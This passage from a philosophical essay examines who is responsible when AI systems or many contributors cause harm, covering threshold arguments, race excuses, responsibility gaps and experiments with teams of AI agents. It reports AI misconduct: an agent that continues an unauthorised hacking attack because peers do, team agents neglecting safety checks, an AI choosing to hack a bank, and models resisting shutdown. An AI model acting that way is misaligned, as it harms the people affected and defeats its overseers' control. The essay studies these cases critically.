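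In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, Parfit also withdrew the appeal to sets of acts, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man can improve the outcome by acting differently on his own, which Parfit pictures as standing in a flat valley on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. He still thinks we may say that the two *together* act wrongly, much as people who are each weak may together be strong. But he holds that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame.

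In the starvation case, this answer is disappointing because it gives no firm a reason to stop, even though it lets us say that the firms together did something terrible. Parfit would rather ask what each person has reason to expect. A firm can't be sure how many others will automate, just as a gunman can't be sure the other gunman will hit.

### A small chance of tipping the balance

Kagan thinks this uncertainty solves the puzzle. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, roughly every 25th sale leads him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know the count has a one-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds. The expected effect is one bird, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with a larger crate each sale is less likely to trigger an order, but the order is proportionally larger.

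Kagan applies this even to the torturers. Suppose someone asks a victim after every turn of the switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change somewhere, and at that point a single turn has made a difference he can feel. A critic could reply that people in borderline discomfort hesitate, so the answer might change without any change in the pain. If Kagan is right, each torturer risks causing noticeable harm with every turn of the switch.

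Suppose a thousand firms are each deciding whether to automate, and a million people will starve if at least 500 do. One firm makes the difference only if exactly 499 of the other 999 automate. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of that is one in 1,000, so a firm that automates adds 1,000 expected deaths. No ordinary saving on wages could justify that. But if the chance of making the difference is one in a billion, the firm adds only 0.001 expected deaths. American regulators usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, which would put the expected harm at a little over $10,000, and many firms would save more than that by automating.

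So the verdict depends on what the firm has reason to believe about the others.

| Belief about the other 999 firms | Chance of being decisive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of them may automate, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each has a 50% chance of automating, independently | About 1 in 40 | About 25,000 |
| Each has a 90% chance of automating, independently | Less than 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | Practically none |
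| 99% confidence in the 90% forecast, 1% in the "equally likely" one | About 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |

Budolfson objects that people often know enough to put themselves in the third row. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour as fuel. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be practically certain that buying one shirt won't change how many he prints, yet Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that it leads, on average, to about one more being printed. Budolfson calls for caution in applying that reasoning to real supply chains, where waste and spare stock act as buffers between a purchase and any change in production.

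Kagan accepts that someone who knows the count is nowhere near a threshold has no reason of this kind to hold back. If 900 firms have already automated, the next one doesn't add to the death toll. The same would be true if nearly all the firms had firmly decided not to automate.

But a firm's forecast about AI is far less reliable than Richard's sales history, because nobody has years of data on societies that automate most of their work. In the last row of the table, a firm that is 99% sure that most others will automate, but admits a 1% chance that its forecast is useless, still faces about ten expected deaths. To get down to one in a billion, it would have to put that chance at no more than one in a million. Budolfson is right that expected harm doesn't always equal average harm, but in the case of AI, few people could know that their own contribution is safe.

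*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) replies differently to Budolfson, by comparing the number of cooperators needed to get past the buffer with the number likely to cooperate. If too few are likely to cooperate, they would achieve nothing even if they all held back, so the advice to each member matches the advice to the group. That removes the apparent contradiction, but the result is bleak. If only a handful of firms would ever hold back, they would have done nothing wrong by automating, though they might still have a duty to persuade the rest.

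The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can explain these cases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes her worry that a person has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. With a million lives at stake, even a very small chance can be a serious reason, as the table shows. Her worry is more persuasive for slight harms, such as a hazier sky.

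### Helping and taking part

Nefsky's own answer is that people can help to bring something about without making the difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016), she describes a voter who sees a vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a win but doesn't think it will decide the election. She thinks such voters are right, and argues elsewhere that an act can make progress towards an outcome even if it won't by itself change which outcome occurs.

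In another of Parfit's cases, many people each have a little water to send to wounded people in a desert, and each donation is too small for anyone to notice. *What Is the Point of Helping?* describes Nefsky's account, on which a donor can still help to relieve the suffering by making a causal contribution that isn't superfluous. Roughly, a contribution isn't superfluous if there is still a chance that the good outcome will fail to happen partly because too few people contribute.

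The account also works for harm. A firm that automates early, while it is still unclear whether 500 firms will, helps to bring about the famine, but a firm that automates after 900 others doesn't, because enough firms had already automated. This seems roughly right, but it would let firms reduce their responsibility by waiting until others had done the damage.

*What is the point of helping?* (2019) objects that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky identifies. The objection is understandable, since a donor who knows that giving water will not change how the wounded feel may wonder what "helping" adds. Nefsky would say that the donor is not entitled to be so sure the water is superfluous, but that brings Nefsky's answer closer to Kagan's than she would like.

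In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, whether or not their part changes the result. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Some aircrews bombed a city already in flames, and perhaps no single plane made much difference to the death toll. But every crew member intentionally took part in destroying the city, so on Kutz's view each is accountable for its destruction.

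This fits an AI laboratory well. Its engineers, managers and safety staff all intend to help build and release the same system, so a programmer can't deny responsibility for the result by pointing out that the code would have been much the same without her. How much blame she deserves is a separate question, and a safety researcher who joined to reduce the danger has a better defence.

Kutz's account is harder to apply to the thousand firms because they have no project in common. Each wants to cut its own costs and would be just as happy if the others didn't automate. Kutz recognises a similar difficulty with drivers who pollute the air. If the shared economy counted as the firms' common project, their victims would be participants in it too.

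People often use "complicity" in a different sense, to mean supporting wrongdoers with one's money. Budolfson points out that buffers are a problem for this idea too, because a purchase that doesn't affect a company's revenue doesn't benefit the company. A single chatbot subscription presumably brings in revenue, but it may not change what the developer builds next.

### "If we do not build it, a rival will"

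Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could often say the same, and most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously from them. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find the excuse hard to refute.

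AI companies can quantify their version of this excuse, which is that a rival will build the system if they don't. Suppose a company thinks its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that if it holds back, there is a 90% chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous one. Holding back cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, which saves 80 million expected lives. Even if the company is 99% sure that the rival will go ahead, holding back saves 8 million. The excuse fully holds only if the rival is certain to build the system and would build it just as early.

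Developers often make the stronger claim that the world is safer if *they* build the system first. In this example, where the rival has a 90% chance of stepping in, that is true only if the rival's system would carry a risk above about 11%. These figures make the laboratory's case look stronger than it is, because they assume that the rival stays out if the laboratory goes ahead. If both build, being first may remove very little of the danger.

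Glover thinks the best reply to the weapons scientist appeals to the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research instead, whereas the next applicant might not. Refusing on principle may make the work less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread. Most of these points apply to an AI researcher, especially a famous one whose resignation would make the news. But Glover admits that they won't always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting the job.

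Small acts can also contribute to what Glover calls spirals. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. A laboratory that enters a race may likewise frighten its rivals into moving faster, and one that slows down may make it easier for them to slow down too. Nobody can say exactly where such a spiral begins, so it is hard to be confident that one laboratory's decision has no effect on the others.

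Glover is less impressed by the question "What if everyone did that?" A state facing armed enemies might conclude from this question that it should disarm, and its enemies might then destroy it. A careful laboratory could make the same mistake by stopping alone and leaving the field to a reckless one. Glover also doubts that fairness always requires people to do their part. If one person stops helping to push a car, the others have to push harder, but voting doesn't become more tiring for others when one person stays at home. A laboratory that races ahead while others pause seems closer to the person who stops pushing, since it benefits from the others' restraint and makes that restraint a greater burden for them.

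Two companies can each give the excuse and each be right about the other. Parfit discusses a case from Donald Regan with the same structure. Suppose the best outcome is that both companies stop, the second best is that both build, and the worst is that only one stops. If both build, each has done the best it could given what the other did, although together they could have done better. Parfit thinks sensible people who care about the outcome will usually solve this problem, because each can see that stopping is the obvious choice for both. But he adds that a "credible joker" could prevent this by persuading each that the other will choose the worse option. False reports about a rival's progress could have the same effect in an AI race. Real companies also want to win, so they need an agreement they can check, and the excuse is weakest for a company that has never sought one.

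Some people would refuse to build a dangerous system even if they knew that refusing would save nobody. Glover connects this attitude with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person should take no part in lies even if lies rule the world. Glover admires people who live this way, but thinks they may be keeping their own consciences clear by letting others come to harm. He mentions Bernard Williams's story in which soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller shoots one of them. A developer who could reduce the danger by building first would face a similar choice. Glover's criticism doesn't apply if building first wouldn't reduce the danger, because refusing would then harm nobody else.

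### Many hands and responsibility voids

When several people inside an organisation have contributed to a disaster, it can be hard to say which of them should answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, writing about public officials. So many people shape a government's decisions that outsiders often can't tell who is responsible. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone in the organisation equally. He argued that investigators should still ask what each official did, knew and could have done.

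Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all played some part. She warned that people would also excuse themselves by blaming the computer or treating bugs as inevitable. Porter and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because so many actors influence how a system behaves.

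The problem of many hands is partly a problem of evidence, which good records would reduce. But on one strict definition, it can happen that nobody is responsible even when all the facts are known. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if that person had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose three directors decide by majority vote whether to release a dangerous system, and all three vote yes. None of them had such an option, because the other two votes could have been enough. If the system kills people, this definition leaves a responsibility gap, which some writers call a *responsibility void*.

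The result changes with the voting rule. If a release needs all three votes, each director could have stopped it, so all three are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion of responsibility* and also consider it a defect, because people can pass the blame to one another. If one director decides alone, there is neither a responsibility gap nor diffusion, but the board no longer makes the decision collectively.

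Having the directors vote one at a time, in the open, helps only in some cases. If the first votes yes and the second votes no, the third decides the outcome and is responsible for voting yes. If the first two both vote yes, the third can't stop the release, and neither of the first two could have been sure of preventing it. Jiang and Naumov describe a similar gap in American clemency. In many states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner, but the board couldn't have done so alone either.

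They also prove that checking a sequential procedure for these defects is hard in general. To rule out a gap, one must show that for *every* series of choices that ends badly, *some* participant had an option that would have worked for *every* later choice by the others. For a procedure written as a compact logical formula, this problem is Π<sub>3</sub>-complete, and checking for diffusion is Π<sub>2</sub>-complete, one level lower. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can solve either problem in all cases. Checking that a procedure has neither defect is only as hard as checking for diffusion. Anyone can check a board of three by hand, but a large company with many overlapping approvals could have gaps that nobody has noticed.

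However, the definition is much narrower than ordinary blame. A director who votes to release a dangerous system can't escape blame by pointing out that two colleagues did the same. On the causal test that Porter and colleagues use, each yes vote is a cause because it is a necessary part of a pair of votes that was enough to approve the release. Jiang and Naumov cite Harry Frankfurt for the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, but Frankfurt stated that principle in order to reject it. Jiang and Naumov's work is more useful for designing institutions. A regulator who can stop a release only with the developer's agreement is in much the same position as the clemency board, and giving the regulator a veto would close the responsibility gap.

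### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 tested whether dividing up work can make harm more likely even when no member of a group wants it. The question has some practical relevance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an AI agent involved in a hacking incident at the software company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

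Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight coders. In the first task, the agents built a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

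Teams gave up more safety than single agents, but the difference varied widely. The table shows how many percentage points they fell short, measured by the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Anthropic model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
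| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Some treated the failure as someone else's job. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only about a sixth of the gap, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the full explanation. The researchers also did not assign these behaviours at random, and they used another AI model to identify them in the transcripts.

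Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification. In another test, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

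Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people and compete for something scarce. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared teams, in which each user had an agent, with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Anthropic's Opus 5 that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. As teams of the smaller Sonnet 5 grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

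Teams sometimes failed even when they had the information they needed. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients whose details arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. When a team failed to get a patient an appointment in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In a third setting, personal assistants placed shared orders before reading one another's messages, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams also did worse than the coordinator in a fourth setting, where agents shared the computers that test software before a release.

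The results resemble what psychologists have found in people. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. But the agents in these studies are weak evidence about human organisations. They don't fear for their jobs or feel shame, and in the first study all the members of a team were copies of one model, trained to follow their instructions closely. Both studies also used tasks that one agent could do alone, whereas running a hospital takes many people.

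The comparison is weakest for the starvation case. The coordinator knows what everyone wants and decides for all of them, but a market of competing firms has no such person. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team lead won't always be available in systems that arise on their own. Within a single company, though, someone usually decides how to divide the work and who can stop it. That decision could make a large difference to the result even if no programmer's contribution does, so a manager who sets up a team with nobody in charge of safety can't use the programmers' excuse that their individual contributions made no difference.

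## Who is responsible when an AI system does the damage

The manager and the programmers may also have the excuse that the AI caused the harm. An AI system might do something terrible even though everyone who built and used it behaved well. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which some people are at fault but outsiders can't easily tell who did what.

### The responsibility-gap argument

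Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual view that blame requires control and knowledge. These conditions are easy to apply to ordinary products. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

It is harder to assign responsibility for harm when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Suppose a robot dog experiments with different ways of walking, finds that galloping saves its battery, and injures a small child by galloping into them. Neither the parents nor the manufacturer knew it would gallop, because it learned this by itself in the family's flat. Inspecting its program might not have helped, since a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that people can't interpret directly. The collision isn't clearly the result of a defect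 either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for the actions of machines they couldn't sufficiently control.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war and added that we can't blame the machine either. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It has detected the surrender, but perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers can say that they warned the army it might attack the wrong targets, or that it has since learned things they never taught it. Sparrow thinks the commander is comparable to an officer who orders long-range artillery fire, accepting that some shells will go astray, only until the weapon really chooses its own targets. After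 that, the commander would be blamed for a decision the commander didn't make.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could destroy it, or dock its wages if it were paid, but Sparrow doesn't think this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. A victim's family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot can no longer play chess online.

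Sparrow thinks this makes using the weapon immoral, because we owe it to the people we kill in war, and to their families, that someone can answer for each death. Matthias, by contrast, thinks modern societies can't do without learning machines, so law and morality will have to find some way to deal with the gap.

"Responsible" can mean several things, though, and philosophers have since distinguished four responsibility gaps. Suppose a public hospital uses an AI system to allocate beds, and the system turns away a patient who then dies.

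- There is a *culpability gap* if nobody deserves blame for the death.
- There is a *moral accountability gap* if the doctors can't explain their own part in it to the family, because they don't understand how the system works.
- There is a *public accountability gap* if health officials can't justify the decision to citizens, perhaps because the company that sold the system keeps its workings secret.
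- There is an *active responsibility gap* if the people who build and use the system don't know what they should do to prevent such deaths, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Matthias and Sparrow argue mainly that there is a culpability gap. The hospital could close the other three gaps through training, openness and better software without finding anyone to blame. It could also close the culpability gap and leave the others open, by disciplining a doctor and telling the family nothing.

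### Choosing to give up control

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that someone who loses control can still be responsible for the harm that follows. For example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car during the seizure, but she chose to drive knowing that she might have one and what could happen if she did. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon makes a similar choice, knowing that such weapons can kill civilians even though nobody can predict which civilian it will kill or when.

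If this is right, people can foresee a harm without foreseeing its details, and they can exercise control by deciding whether to release a system, even if nobody controls the system afterwards. Matthias comes close to admitting both points. He grants that engineers can predict the performance of learning lifts statistically, though not the particular failure that keeps an executive waiting on the 34th floor. He adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats these as side issues, but for an AI company they are most of what matters, because people who blame a company for a dangerous system usually blame it for releasing the system, not for each thing the system did.

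Both sides of the debate use child soldiers as an example. Sparrow thinks a child who kills civilians is too independent for the officer to control and too young to be responsible, so nobody is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* predicts that most people would hold the officer responsible, which seems right. But the officer is a little easier to blame than someone who releases an AI system, because sending a child into battle is wrong whatever happens next, while releasing an AI system isn't wrong in itself.

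The driver with epilepsy raises a similar problem for the chapter's general rule that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if it goes wrong. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills cyclists, but few people would blame a careful, healthy driver whose tyre burst. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because her risk was much too high. So learning machines provide no special excuse, but blame still depends on whether the risk was reasonable, as it does for other kinds of recklessness and negligence.

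The chapter also accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. This exception may protect a small firm in the starvation case, but it does little for the leading AI developers. Their published safety frameworks, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out, already describe models that undermine safeguards or interfere with attempts to shut them down, so these developers can hardly call such behavior unforeseeable.

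### Owing an answer without being at fault

Some accidents are nobody's fault, but Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can still be responsible for them. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. He isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. The child's parents can fairly ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

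Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. People are strictly answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. This is milder than strict liability in law, under which someone can have to pay compensation, or even be convicted, however careful they were. The lorry driver can avoid blame by showing he took care.

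The argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't vanish when we fail to act on it. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, after the accident, the driver's reason to keep pedestrians safe remains as a reason to do the next best thing for the family. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement the driver made and might need to reconsider. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

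With a self-driving car, many people could be in the lorry driver's position. Kiener imagines that Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Both people had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer to the victims, along with any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Sharing responsibility doesn't release anyone from answering. Kiener concludes that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility where others see a gap.

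When many people share responsibility, victims can't question them all, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for what a military robot does. This would give victims somebody to question, though a volunteer with no say over the robot's design or use would be little more than a scapegoat.

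A critic might object that Kiener answers a different question, since Matthias and Sparrow were asking who deserves blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is missing *and* we need it. If everyone involved has given an honest account and none of them is at fault, it is hard to see what blame would add. This argument is persuasive for the crash in the fog, but it depends on honest accounts, and a company facing lawsuits has good reason to say as little as possible.

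Strict answerability also weakens the excuse that a rival would have built a dangerous system anyway. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up and crash, but a fault in Carol's backup software would have caused the same crash otherwise. Kiener holds that only Dan must answer for the crash, because Carol's software did not contribute to it. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a deadly system must answer for the deaths it causes, even if a competitor was about to build one.

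The idea is less useful in the starvation case, because a firm that buys accounting software probably has no duty to guard against famine, though it does have a duty to guard against payroll errors and stolen data.

### Gaps we might accept

The philosopher John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. In what he calls tragic choices, every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years, whichever patient she chooses. Letting a machine choose could spare her guilt that does nobody any good. The hospital still has to decide what rule the machine follows, so perhaps responsibility moves from the doctor to a committee, but that may be an improvement. The argument applies only where somebody must lose whatever happens, so it doesn't cover a company that rushes out a dangerous system to beat its competitors.

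*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a different defense of responsibility gaps, based on the purposes of holding people responsible. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, which engineers can sometimes do by repairing the system. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, and a funeral can do that even if no one is to blame. Both points seem reasonable when a hiring program unjustly rejects someone or a weapon kills one soldier.

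### Blaming the nearest human, or the machine

People looking for someone to blame may also settle on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The safety driver in Uber's test car, who alone faced criminal liability, comes close to this description. The commander and the occupant of a self-driving car, whom *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* identifies as the most obvious culprits, might also come close. The occupant chose to use the car but knows far less about its faults than the manufacturer does.

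Singhal describes the opposite danger, that blaming the machine can shield the people behind it. A model's judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles, and other people decide which safeguards to put around it. In Singhal's view, developers and journalists who say that a model has "gone rogue" are reporting "a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine".

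This is good advice about where to look, but investigators who follow it may still find nobody at fault. Singhal accepts that training can produce behaviour that no contributor anticipated, and would hold people accountable only according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. That standard excuses the millions of people whose writing ended up in the training data, but not the company that chose the data and released the model.

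### Holding the AI responsible

Whether a machine could deserve the blame depends on what responsibility requires. Like Sparrow, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that a responsible being must be able to feel the effects of other people's blame. Such a being must also understand what it is doing, weigh the alternatives and decide for itself, because a dog can feel the effects of blame, yet nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

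According to the chapter, today's machines fail the first test, but later ones might pass. If a scientist gradually replaced all of a person's neurons with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to insist that the person could no longer feel pain. Sparrow points out that a robot soldier that could feel pain would defeat its own purpose, because armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, and we would have to mourn this robot as we mourn a soldier.

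Other philosophers doubt that responsibility requires feelings. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, partly because he sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can include machines. Hyungrae Noh argues that people and AI systems can share responsibility, using an account of agency that doesn't require consciousness. On these views, correcting a system or taking it out of service could count as holding it responsible. But like the "accountability" that Floridi and Sanders proposed, this wouldn't settle whether any person did wrong.

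*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers which rights and duties it would be useful to give AI systems, without settling what they really are. One of its models is maritime law. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself, without treating it as conscious, and sell it to pay the people it has harmed. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or cancel its registration. For agents with known owners, the paper suggests a version of the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that slave owners could grant to slaves for business ventures. Regulators could require each agent to have its own capital or insurance.

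The main objection to such schemes is that companies would use their machines to avoid liability. The *peculium* limited the owner's liability to the amount in the fund. Similarly, a company could give a dangerous agent a small fund, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue a piece of software. The agent might also copy itself under a new name, much as a failed business reopens as a new company to escape its debts. Legislators could prevent some of this by keeping the owner liable alongside the agent. The agent's own liability would then matter most when nobody can find an owner.

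### Agents that keep running

Ownerless agents will probably become more common as AI systems act on their own for longer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps working for years after its owner has died. It might be useful, perhaps as a trusted referee in disputes, until circumstances change and its decisions start to do harm.

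An owner who set up an AI agent with no way to stop it is still at fault, even if they are dead or can't be found. A responsibility gap is more plausible if the owner took proper precautions and the harm came from changes nobody could have expected years earlier.

Even if running an AI agent for a long time weakens the programmer's responsibility, as Matthias argues, it may strengthen the case against whoever can still intervene. The driver with epilepsy decides once, before she sets off, but someone who could switch off an agent and lets it run is in effect deciding again every day, with more evidence each time about how it behaves.

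Holding human overseers responsible is fair only if they can realistically intervene. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would eventually stop requiring human approval for attacks, because combat would move faster than people can decide and enemies would target the communication links. An overseer who has two seconds to veto a decision is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

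### How people divide the blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge such cases, with nearly 700 British and American participants. In most versions, participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. The versions differed in what a user had asked the system to do. In two versions, the AI gave the instructions and the user did the hacking, and others included the system's developer.

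Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, deserved blame and could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. The table shows the average blame ratings from three of the experiments.

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | |
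| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | |
| The AI orders the user to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and the user decides to hack | 94 | 26 | |
| The user orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, the AI decides to hack, and the developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

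The first row describes misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. The second and third describe misalignment, in which the AI adopts a harmful method or goal that nobody asked for. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. When only one party chose the crime, participants blamed that party more. They blamed an AI that chose its own goal no more than one that chose only its method. Ratings of causation followed much the same pattern.

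Participants seem to have divided blame between the humans, although they could have given everyone 100. When the developer was added to the misalignment story, the user's rating fell from 50 to 36, even though this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's rating did not change significantly. In the fifth experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating for the same request fell to 28. If this effect is general, a company might make its customers look less guilty just by describing its system in more detail.

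Carro and Lagnado think their results conflict with the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts on its own initiative. The results are good evidence that the public won't readily accept that nobody is to blame. But the gap argument is about who *deserves* blame, and public opinion can't settle that. The developer in these stories had clearly done something wrong, either ignoring a test result or failing to test properly. No participant judged a careful developer, which is the case that matters most for Matthias's argument. The stories were also about a bank theft, and people may judge mass death differently.

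In the misalignment stories that mentioned only a user and an AI, participants put most of the blame on the AI, which supports Singhal's worry. A news report about a "rogue" model could easily have the same effect. Singhal recommends that writers of incident reports ask who made the decisions as well as what the model did. Participants gave the developer high blame ratings when a story included one, which suggests that readers would pay attention to this information.

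### From one accident to a catastrophe

Most of these arguments start from a single accident in a society that can deal with it. Matthias notes that if a Mars rover falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other faultless accidents. No insurer could pay for a famine that killed a billion people. In the starvation case, the wages that governments tax have also disappeared, and the fund attached to an AI agent would help even less.

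The reasons for tolerating responsibility gaps also weaken when the harm is catastrophic. Engineers can repair a biased hiring program after its first mistake, but they may not get a second chance with a system that has escaped human control. A funeral can honour one soldier, but it would be an insult as the only response to a million avoidable deaths. Danaher's argument could still apply to some of the survivors' choices, such as how to ration food, but it would not excuse whoever caused the shortage.

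The argument from foreseeable kinds of harm holds up best, because it concerns a decision people make before the damage. If a company's leaders release a system without good reason, knowing it might kill millions, they are to blame even if no court survives to try them.

Under strict answerability, developers owe an explanation for a disaster even if they did nothing wrong, but this requires someone to ask and someone to reply. If a disaster killed a billion people, the other seven billion could still demand an explanation. After extinction nobody could, so the people at risk would have to get their answer beforehand, while the company could still decide not to release the system. The same limit applies to a "blank check", a volunteer's advance promise to take responsibility for harm the system causes. A general could keep a promise to stand trial if a robot killed ten civilians, but not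 if it killed everyone.

Sparrow's conclusion may be even stronger for a system that could kill everyone. He objects to weapons when nobody could *fairly* be held responsible for the deaths they cause. A system that killed everyone would fail his test in a simpler way, because nobody would be left to hold even a clearly guilty developer responsible. That is a reason not to risk building such a system, even if learning machines create no responsibility gap.

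## Duties to change a harmful system without blame

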